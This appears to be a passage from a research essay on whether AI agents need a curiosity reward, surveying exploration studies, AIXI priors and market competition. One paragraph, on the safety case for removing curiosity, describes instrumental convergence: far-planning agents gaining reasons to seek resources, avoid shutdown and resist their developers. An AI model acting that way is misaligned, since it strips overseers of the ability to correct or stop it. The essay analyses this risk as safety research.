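Other researchers have also had to supply the calculation from outside the model. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 42 people in a version of Battleship where players can ask questions about hidden ships. Many models asked uninformative questions but improved when the researchers added a method that scores each question by how much its answer should reveal. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a rule for deciding when to ask a user for clarification. The rule weighs the expected benefit of the answer against the bother to the user. In tasks that included booking flights and diagnosing illness, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned ones.

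Later models explore far better, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, so these failures may be weak evidence about an agent capable of inventing solar cells. But they show that an agent can reason well about information and still go wrong because it misjudges what it already knows.

### Does experience teach an agent to inquire?

Byrnes assumes that the agent has learned that seeking information works, but training can also teach the opposite. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe a bandit problem in which the first option always gives more reward than the average option but less than the best. An agent with memory should try the others and then stick with the best. Early in training, though, the agent hasn't learned to use what it finds, so it may discover the best option and then fail to choose it again. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward, and training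 makes it explore less. Once it stops making discoveries, it can't learn to use them.

In their experiment, a standard method that trained the agent on total reward scored 56. Thompson sampling, which needs no such training, scored 123. In two other tests, which involved searching rooms or mazes, Norman and Clune included HyperX, a method that adds a reward for novelty and reduces it to zero over the course of training. That is close to what Byrnes proposes, but the agents hardly learned to explore. They scored −0.2 in one test, where the method Norman and Clune recommend scored 2.0, and 0.07 in the other, where it scored 0.47.

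Their method trains two policies. One exploits, aiming for the highest score it can get with the information available. The other explores, and training reinforces its behaviour when the first policy then scores better. Exploration is therefore rewarded for being useful, not for novelty itself. After training, the developers combine the two policies and choose how long to explore before exploiting. Their agent scored 128 on the bandit problem.

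These small agents lacked the general knowledge to understand why experiments help. Byrnes's agent could work that out from what it knows about science, even if it had never benefited from an experiment of its own. Still, the results show that an agent doesn't always have the right habits once its curiosity reward is phased out, so a developer should check that the agent inquires well without the reward before relying on it.

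Rentschler and Roberts, whose small agents learned to explore from task reward alone, avoided the early problem differently, by training them on records of random actions. The agents therefore didn't have to discover for themselves that unfamiliar actions can lead to reward. This fits Byrnes's view that exploration has to come from some source at the beginning, but that source needn't be a curiosity reward.

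### A task long enough to repay the cost

Suppose an experiment would take the solar-cell agent 10 days and has a 20% chance of revealing a method that speeds up the rest of its work by 25%. On average, the agent gains 0.05 days of work for each day that remains, so the experiment is worth running only if more than 200 days remain. If ten copies of the agent share the result, the threshold falls to 20 days.

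Rentschler and Roberts tested agents in small grids with hidden goals, where a score of 1 meant doing as well as an agent that already knew the grid. Agents scored 0.67 when they stayed in the same grid for an average of 30 episodes, but did no better than random play when they got a new grid after every episode. Agents trained to consider only the current episode scored 0.41 with 30 episodes per grid.

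Gwern Branwen's essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* gives a more general account of when curiosity is useful. The environment has to contain something new to learn, but it can't be so unpredictable that the knowledge is useless. The agent also has to be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of learning. If any of these conditions is missing, curiosity isn't useful and training won't produce it. When all are present, an ideal agent may look curious, but it places no value on information for its own sake and stops inquiring once more information isn't worth the effort.

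Branwen goes further than Byrnes and doubts that a curiosity reward is necessary even early in training. An agent can learn from records of what people have done, practise in simulation, or share experience with a large fleet of copies. The fleet can also explore without any copy being curious. Each copy acts on one theory of the world until it succeeds or fails, and all of them then learn from the result. Branwen doesn't test this argument experimentally, and several of his substitutes rely on exploration by others. Records of human behaviour, for example, may teach an agent how to run a laboratory, but they don't include designs for solar cells that nobody has invented yet.

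The need for a long task also weakens the safety case for removing curiosity. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes traces instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, to preferences about the future. Preferences about the distant future especially encourage it because investments then have time to produce benefits. He regards learned curiosity as an example of the same tendency. So an agent that plans far enough ahead to inquire well without a curiosity reward also has reasons to resist its developers. A developer could limit how far ahead it plans, but would lose some of the inquiry.

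### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Value-of-information calculations compare options already on a list. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial on choosing experiments, points out that scientists often credit breakthroughs to accidents, such as running an experiment incorrectly. Nobody could have calculated the value of that version of the experiment beforehand, because it hadn't been considered.

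Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have made the best-known case for searching without a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One method kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. It succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, because the robots kept ending up in dead ends near the exit. The other method, novelty search, ignored the exit and kept networks whose robots finished in places where few others had. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Lehman and Stanley argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. For example, on a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked, a picture of a car descended from one of an alien's face.

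If great discoveries come about this way, an agent that thinks only about solar cells may never make them. The natural reply is that the robots were searching from scratch. Their networks changed by random mutation and had no map of the maze, so their only guide was distance to the exit, which was misleading. A person with a map can see that the route out first leads away from the exit. Byrnes's agent likewise has a model of the world and can plan a detour through basic chemistry. His argument already grants that an agent needs curiosity while starting from scratch.

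This reply works as long as the agent's model covers the relevant subject. At the edge of what anyone understands, even a very knowledgeable agent has no model to plan with, and it is in much the same position as the robots. It could still plan for surprises as a class. If one in 500 unexplained laboratory results leads to something worth $10 million, following up such a result is worth $20,000 on average, and the agent should do so whenever this costs less. It can do this without foreseeing any particular discovery, but it needs to know how often such discoveries happen, which is hard to estimate. Even if the rate really is one in 500, an agent that follows up 500 odd results has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and might wrongly give up.

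A curiosity reward would keep the agent looking after such a run of bad luck, so removing it seems most likely to hurt here, though how much is unclear. Novelty search can also fail. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, it usually did, because the robots could keep reaching new places outside. I'd want to see novelty search compared with a well-informed planner on an unsolved scientific problem, and neither the maze nor the pictures are close to such a test.

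### A perfect planner that never looks

Even if the agent could perfectly calculate the value of every possible experiment given its beliefs, unfortunate initial beliefs could keep it ignorant forever.

The standard model of such a planner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It starts with a prior that gives each environment a weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It explores exactly when it expects exploring to lead to more reward. But Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI fails to approach the best possible behaviour in some environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly it can fail.

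Their construction starts with any fixed policy, such as "always work with silicon", and an ordinary prior, ξ. They then invent an environment, ν, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. They mix the two into a new prior

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

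where ε is a small number. While the agent works with silicon, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can make hell more or less likely. Its belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that leaving silicon would be ruinous, so it expects at most about 0.0099 from trying something else, even if the alternative might be perfect. It stays with silicon as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 from it, so it might go on earning 0.02 when another material would have earned 1. A curiosity reward would help only if it were large. If silicon earned 0.5, the curiosity reward would have to add about 0.49 for the agent to try anything else.

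The theorem applies to Bayesian agents in general, but it proves only that some prior has this effect, and Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural. It also requires that permanent punishment be possible. In a broad class of environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, a Bayesian planner that looks far enough ahead approaches optimal behaviour. The threat of permanent punishment also doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward.

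A practical agent also generalises from other people's experience, which this prior doesn't allow. If other laboratories have tried a material without disaster, the agent will conclude that the material is probably safe in its own laboratory too. In the construction, disaster follows only from this agent's own departure from silicon, so other laboratories' results give it no evidence that switching is safe.

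A less extreme prior can still cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose silicon earns 0.5, and the agent thinks a new process would earn 0.8, or 0 if it ruins the laboratory. The agent will stay with silicon if it puts the chance of ruin above 37.5%. If the true chance is 1%, it is making a serious mistake that its work with silicon may never reveal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, can alleviate AIXI's problem. But an agent that explores more than its beliefs justify risks trying a process that does ruin the laboratory.

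### An agent that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. They prove that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if fatal mistakes stay possible. "Incapacitated" means that the agent permanently loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, that would mean losing many other abilities too.

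The proof relies on the guarantee covering every computable environment. Suppose the agent has mixed two chemicals 50 times, with poor results, and never mixes them again. In one such environment, everything the agent has seen so far is the same, but the 51st attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt would do badly there, so the guarantee would be false. The same argument applies to the 52nd attempt and every later one. The agent therefore has to keep trying everything forever, including actions that might destroy it. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

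The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers nearly perfect reward forever, since an agent that found such reward could safely stop looking. For the three best-known agents with guarantees of this kind, the result holds even without that assumption. One of them uses Thompson sampling. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced another, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, so it behaves much like an agent with a curiosity reward. A weaker guarantee, that the agent does as well as possible on average over time, leads to a similar result if opportunities for destruction keep coming up often enough.

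An ordinary curiosity reward comes with no such guarantee. A real agent runs for a limited time and can rule out many possibilities from what it already knows. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he rightly never tried. The theorem shows that no amount of exploration can be both safe in dangerous environments and sure to find the best policy in all of them. It doesn't follow that a curious solar-cell agent will blow up its laboratory.

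Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable for an agent like AIXI to stop exploring. In their example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent stops trying. With the replaceable coin, a patient agent kept going back because a new coin could arrive at any time, but here a long run without reward is good evidence that none will ever come.

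One proposed alternative to agents that try everything is Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor choose an action when it expects to learn a lot from the result. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Under certain assumptions, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both a weak mentor and the agents that try everything. However, the mentor must be trusted not to do anything disastrous. A developer who turned off a solar-cell agent's curiosity could similarly let chemists choose some of its experiments, but neither the agent nor the chemists would test a material that hadn't occurred to any of them.

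## Two firms competing for users: does competition reward exploration?

A developer who turns off an agent's curiosity will lose customers if rivals leave it on and their agents invent better solar cells. AI safety researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the safer of two designs.

For a curiosity reward, the safety cost is the value of the best product with the reward minus the value of the best product without it. Suppose removing the reward lowers yearly profit by $10 million, but spending $1 million on another way of exploring recovers $8 million. The safety cost is then $3 million rather than $10 million, and it determines how strongly competition pushes the developer to keep the reward.

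### The case for agents that choose their own experiments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will favour AI that acts over AI that only answers questions. One reason is speed. If human approval takes half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of decisions, so companies will be tempted to remove the human.

The other reason is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material fails above some temperature within a 1,000-degree range, and an agent wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 attempts, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes 10. Branwen cites theoretical results in which choosing examples similarly reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

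Branwen adds that an agent can always match a passive system by choosing not to act, so it should do at least as well given enough data and a long enough future to benefit from exploring. Regulation and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but "the pressure will always be there". If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited.

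This is a good argument for choosing experiments, but planned inquiry does that too, without a reward for novelty. One of the essay's examples also weakens the case for exploring after release. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions not found in those games. It did that exploring in simulated games, where bad moves didn't harm customers.

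The argument also depends on the developer still having customers when exploration improves the product. Exploring makes the product slightly worse at first, and users can leave.

### Why careful users punish exploration

*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models a market in which users can leave. Two firms face the same bandit problem, such as which of several layouts to use for search results. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses a firm. The firm picks an option, the user is either satisfied (a reward of 1) or not (0), and only that firm sees the result. Each option satisfies a fixed share of users, but the firms don't know these shares at the start. The firms don't compete on price. Each commits to a learning algorithm in advance, tries to attract as many users as possible, and doesn't react to its rival.

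In the theoretical version, users know both algorithms and the starting odds but don't see earlier users' results. They can still work out the expected reward from each firm when they arrive. If every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward, however small the difference, the greedy algorithm is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other algorithm, whatever the rival does.

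Suppose option A is known to satisfy 60% of users, while option B satisfies either 90% or 20%, with equal odds. A firm that tried B for a while could then satisfy 75% of users on average, because it would use B if B turned out to be good and A otherwise. But the first user expects a 60% chance of satisfaction from a greedy firm, which uses A, and 55% from a firm about to try B, so she picks the greedy firm. The exploring firm gets no users and learns nothing, so every later user faces the same choice and also picks the greedy firm, and neither firm learns whether B is better than A.

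The general proof works the same way. No algorithm can offer the next user a higher expected reward than the greedy algorithm can with the same information, so a firm looks worse than its greedy rival the first time it explores. Aridor and colleagues prove that every user from that point on chooses the rival, which keeps collecting data while the exploring firm gets none and can't improve.

User loyalty can remove even a firm's incentive to learn. If users always choose the same firm when the two look equally good, that firm can keep all of them with an algorithm that never updates its first guess.

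### When users compare less carefully

Now suppose a tenth of users pick a firm at random, perhaps because they have never compared the two. Each firm then gets at least 5% of users whatever it does, so an exploring firm keeps learning. If its algorithm is much better than its rival's, it eventually wins every user who does compare.

"Much better" has a precise meaning here. Let B(n) be how far an algorithm is expected to fall short of the best option after n users, and let m be the smallest share of users that a firm can get. From some point on, the better algorithm has to satisfy

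$$\frac{B_1(mn/2)}{B_2(n)} < \frac{1}{2}$$

so it must have less than half its rival's shortfall despite having far fewer users to learn from. Suppose the two shortfalls are 1/√n and 1/∛n. The condition then holds once n passes 512/m³. That is about 4.1 million users if a tenth choose at random, and about 33,000 if half do. The exploring firm may overtake earlier, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but a company that needs customers this year can't count on the theorem.

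A rival can also copy the better algorithm and replace some of its choices with greedy ones. The copy learns less from each user but looks slightly better to the next, so it attracts nearly every user who compares the two. When a tenth of users choose at random, this works as long as the copy makes no more than about 94% of its choices greedily. Each firm therefore has a reason to explore somewhat less than the other, and often no pair of algorithms is stable.

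In a third version, users respond gradually, so a slightly worse firm loses only a few of them. A modest advantage in learning is then enough for the firm with the better algorithm to attract more new users than its rival. But the theorem guarantees it only slightly more than half of new users, and the guaranteed margin shrinks as the rival learns.

Aridor and colleagues describe the pattern as an inverted U. A firm gains nothing from a better algorithm when users choose entirely at random, and exploring is ruinous when users react to the smallest difference. Exploring helps the firm between these extremes. Economists have drawn similar curves for competition and innovation since Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1940s, but they usually explain them by research spending and profits. Here the curve comes entirely from the effect of exploration on a firm's reputation.

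### Simulated markets

The simulations, which first appeared in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019), assume that users know less. Each user sees each firm's reputation score, which is the average reward of the last 100 users who chose it, and picks the firm with the higher score. There are 10 options and 2,000 users. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of payoffs for each of three kinds of problem. Before competition starts, each firm serves some users who can't choose between firms, which gives it a score and some data.

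The table shows the average market share of a firm that uses Thompson sampling when its rival is greedy.

| Kind of problem | After 20 early users | After 250 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many options very good or very bad | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Success rates spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One option at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With only 20 early users, the exploring firm loses in two of the three problems. Thompson sampling uses its first rounds to try options that are sometimes terrible, which lowers its score just as users start to compare the firms. In the third problem no option is terrible, so exploring lowers the score only slightly. With 250 early users, the exploring firm wins in all three problems.

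Early losses can be permanent because of what Aridor and colleagues call a death spiral, in which a firm with a lower score gets fewer users, learns less and falls further behind. In the first problem, with 20 early users, all 2,000 users went to the same firm in at least half of the simulated markets. Even with 500 early users, half of the markets had settled on one firm within 87 rounds.

Random users helped the exploring firm here too, but slowly. When a tenth of users chose a firm at random in the first problem, the exploring firm had 43% of the market after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, its share stayed at about 30%.

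Users also can't tell from the scores how badly a greedy firm can fail. In the problem with one good option, a greedy firm either finds that option and does slightly better than Thompson sampling, or gets stuck and does much worse. Because users consider only which score is higher, a firm that usually wins by a little can take more of the market than its average quality would suggest.

### A head start makes exploring worthwhile

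In some of the simulations, one firm serves users alone before the other arrives. The next table shows the first firm's market share once it competes with a greedy newcomer, in the problem where many options are very good or very bad.

| Users served before the rival arrives | First firm uses Thompson sampling | First firm is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 67% |
| 200 | 88% | 70% |
| 500 | 91% | 70% |

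With a head start of 50 users, the first firm still did better by being greedy, but with 200 it did much better by exploring, because it could finish the early exploration that gives users worse results before anyone could leave. Once the head start was long enough, Thompson sampling was the first firm's best choice in all three kinds of problem. The newcomer did best by being greedy in the two kinds where early exploration gives users much worse results.

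A head start gives a firm both data and a reputation, and Aridor and colleagues tested each alone. A first firm that explored kept 85% of the market against a greedy newcomer when it had the data from 200 early users but not the reputation, and 66% when it had the reputation but not the data. Most of the advantage comes from what the firm learned, and the firm keeps that part even if no paying customer sees the exploration.

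AI developers usually have something like this head start, because they train and test a model for months before release. Under the competition model, they have a strong reason to explore during that time, but much less reason to let a new product experiment on customers who can compare it with a rival's.

### Changing payoffs and patient users

The success rates in this model never change, so a firm that has found the best option can stop exploring for good. Aridor and colleagues say that in a changing world the competition would be between relatively mature firms, and they leave that case to future work.

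The replaceable coin gives a rough idea of how the result might differ. Suppose two firms have reputation scores based on their last 100 tosses, and both use coin 1, which pays 80% of the time. One of them also retries coin 2 every 128 tosses, the best interval when the chance of a swap is 0.001. A failed retry lowers its score by an average of 0.008, which users would hardly notice because luck alone typically moves the score by about 0.04. When a retry succeeds, the score rises towards 1 and stays there for an average of 2,000 tosses, while the greedy firm stays near 0.8. A mature firm could therefore win by exploring in a market where a new firm that explored would lose. If there were a hundred neglected options to retry instead of one, though, the small losses would add up to a drop that users would notice.

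The users also care only about their own next reward. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) instead studies users who care about their total reward over time. Each user picks one of two platforms at the start and stays there, so exploration that raises later rewards can attract users.

With a single user, competition gives that user the best algorithm available. With many users, and platforms that each learn only from their own users' data, the market can settle anywhere between the best service that one user's data would allow and the best that everybody's data would allow. A platform with a mediocre algorithm can survive because its large user base supplies more data, and once it has every user, a newcomer with a better algorithm can't attract any.

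Sharing data between the platforms removes that advantage, but when one platform tests a risky option, only its users bear the loss, while both platforms learn the result. Users therefore prefer whichever platform explores a little less. In the two-option problem the paper analyses, both platforms explore less than would be best for users as a whole. Patient users reward some exploration, but they would still prefer that others do it.

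People in experiments sometimes behave in the same way. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that several studies found less exploration when participants could watch each other, although the overall evidence is mixed.

### Competing to be first among many

Reliability is valuable in a market with two firms, but competing to be the best of many is different. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) shows this with a simple model in which each organisation's performance is a random draw from a bell curve and only the highest draw wins. March describes the returns from exploration as less certain than those from exploitation, so exploring tends to make performance more variable.

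Suppose ordinary firms average 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, while one firm explores so much that it averages only 97.5, with a standard deviation of 15. The table applies March's model to this case.

| Number of rivals | Chance of winning for an ordinary firm | Chance for the more variable firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 20% | 22% |
| 10 | 9% | 13% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% |

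The variable firm has a lower average, which puts it at a disadvantage against one rival, because only the average matters in that case. Against 100 rivals, it is almost four times as likely to win as an ordinary firm. A race to patent the first good solar cell of a new kind might work this way.

Variability is a disadvantage when the aim is to avoid coming last. A hospital choosing a delivery robot probably cares more about avoiding the worst one than about getting the best, so suppliers gain little from offering an unpredictable robot.

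The model also assumes that each organisation's result is independent and that a very bad result carries no extra loss. An AI company that causes a serious accident may lose far more than one race. A company can also make its results more variable without making its agents curious. March suggests that several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort in a race to be first, even if they do worse on average, because one of them may turn out exceptionally well.

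### Cheaper ways to explore

Simulation protects customers completely, and it works well when the developer knows the rules, as in Go. But a simulated hospital contains the basement as it was when someone last measured it. Practicing there can help a robot learn to search, but an outdated model can't reveal a new shortcut, as in Sutton's maze. Somebody still has to collect new information and update the simulator.

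Testing on a small share of real traffic does provide new information. Suppose a familiar option satisfies 80% of users and a new one would satisfy 85%. Showing the new option to about 470 users would detect the improvement four times out of five, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. For a product with a million users a day, that is less than 0.05% of one day's traffic. If the new option satisfied only 60%, average satisfaction that day would fall by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to show in a reputation score. A company with 1,000 users a day would lose more than 9 points if it ran the same test in one day, so it would have to spread the test over weeks.

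This method needs no curiosity reward, because a simple random rule can choose who sees which option. It also lets the developer approve the list of options in advance. The method is less practical when there are many options or when a bad one can do serious damage. Google's recommender can show an obscure video to a few hundred people with little harm, but a medical company can't test a drug dose this way.

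A third possibility is to let a few supervised copies explore and share what they find. In the coin game with a 0.001 chance of a swap, suppose one copy only tosses coin 2. It earns 0.5 per toss on average. The others see every result and choose accordingly, which earns them almost 0.9. With more than about 65 copies, the group earns more on average than if every copy explored alone. The cost of supervision is also spread across the group. If watching the exploring copy costs as much as running 20 others, it adds 2% to the cost of running 1,000.

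Computer tournaments suggest that such a group doesn't need many explorers. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* describes one by Rendell and colleagues in which payoffs changed over time and strategies that relied heavily on learning from others did well. But learning from others isn't necessarily better than learning alone, a problem known as Rogers' paradox, which *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* discusses. Copying saves effort while others explore, but when nearly everyone copies, hardly anyone notices that the world has changed. Self-interested learners can end up there because each would rather copy. A developer can prevent this by assigning some copies of the agent to explore.

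The exploring copies also have to remain different from the rest, because a copy that always shared the group's current opinion would have little reason to look anywhere new. In another of March's models, 50 members of an organisation and its official beliefs gradually adapt to each other. The beliefs concern 30 facts, each with a 2% chance of changing per period. The official beliefs become more accurate at first, then fall to chance level, because once everyone agrees there is nobody left to learn from. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period with newcomers who hold random beliefs keeps knowledge at a moderate level, even though the average newcomer knows less than the person who left. The collapse is more extreme in this model than it would be for robots, because the members never observe the facts directly.

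Safety depends partly on how the copies share their findings. If the developer gives the exploring copies a curiosity reward and then copies their weights to every other agent, they may all acquire the same habit of exploring. Sharing only the results, such as "the basement now takes three minutes", avoids this.

Shared results are useless when conditions are local, since a robot in one hospital learns nothing about the basement of another. But even there, exploring on a schedule may be enough. In the original example, the basement route takes two minutes longer than the east corridor, so trying it once every 500 trips adds an average of about a quarter of a second per trip.

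### Learning from a rival

A developer can also copy what another company learns by exploring. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that see data only from the users who choose them. Such a firm can come to serve its existing users very well and everyone else poorly, so outsiders never join and the firm never learns to serve them.

The proposed remedy is for a firm to query its rivals' models and train on the answers. In a test on predicting employment from census data, this raised one firm's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, within about a point of a model trained on everybody's data. About 50 queried examples were enough for most of the gain. The method requires either a good model to query, such as a known market leader's, or knowledge of which rival serves which users best.

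A cautious developer could use this method to reduce what it gives up for safety, since it would get some of the benefit of a rival's curious agent without building one. But it would always be somewhat behind, and it could learn only what the rival's product reveals. It could easily copy a published recommendation, for example, but not a secret manufacturing process. If every developer relied on copying, there would also be less new knowledge to copy. *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration* (Seo, Wang and Parkes, 2026) models a related conflict, in which sellers on a marketplace decide how much to explore while the marketplace's owner may imitate their successful products.

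### Where the pressure would remain

All these substitutes work best when someone can list the options in advance or when mistakes have minor consequences. Frontier research often meets neither condition. If curiosity makes an agent more likely to find a material nobody thought of testing, and the first company to find it takes most of the profit, a company that gives up curiosity for safety could lose a lot of money.

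It could also be large for agents designed around curiosity from the start. Csaky (2026) proposes a research programme for agents that develop through curiosity, in the form of a reward for learning progress. Removing that reward during development would remove what mainly drives the agent's learning, so a developer would probably need a different training method.

The pressure looks weaker for most of today's products. Search engines, recommenders and delivery robots have known alternatives that a company can test on a schedule, and most large companies have enough users that each would bear little of the loss from exploring. The pressure would be greatest on a small company competing with many others to make a single discovery. It has few customers or copies over which to spread the loss, and it may not be able to afford the extra independent projects that could replace a curious agent.
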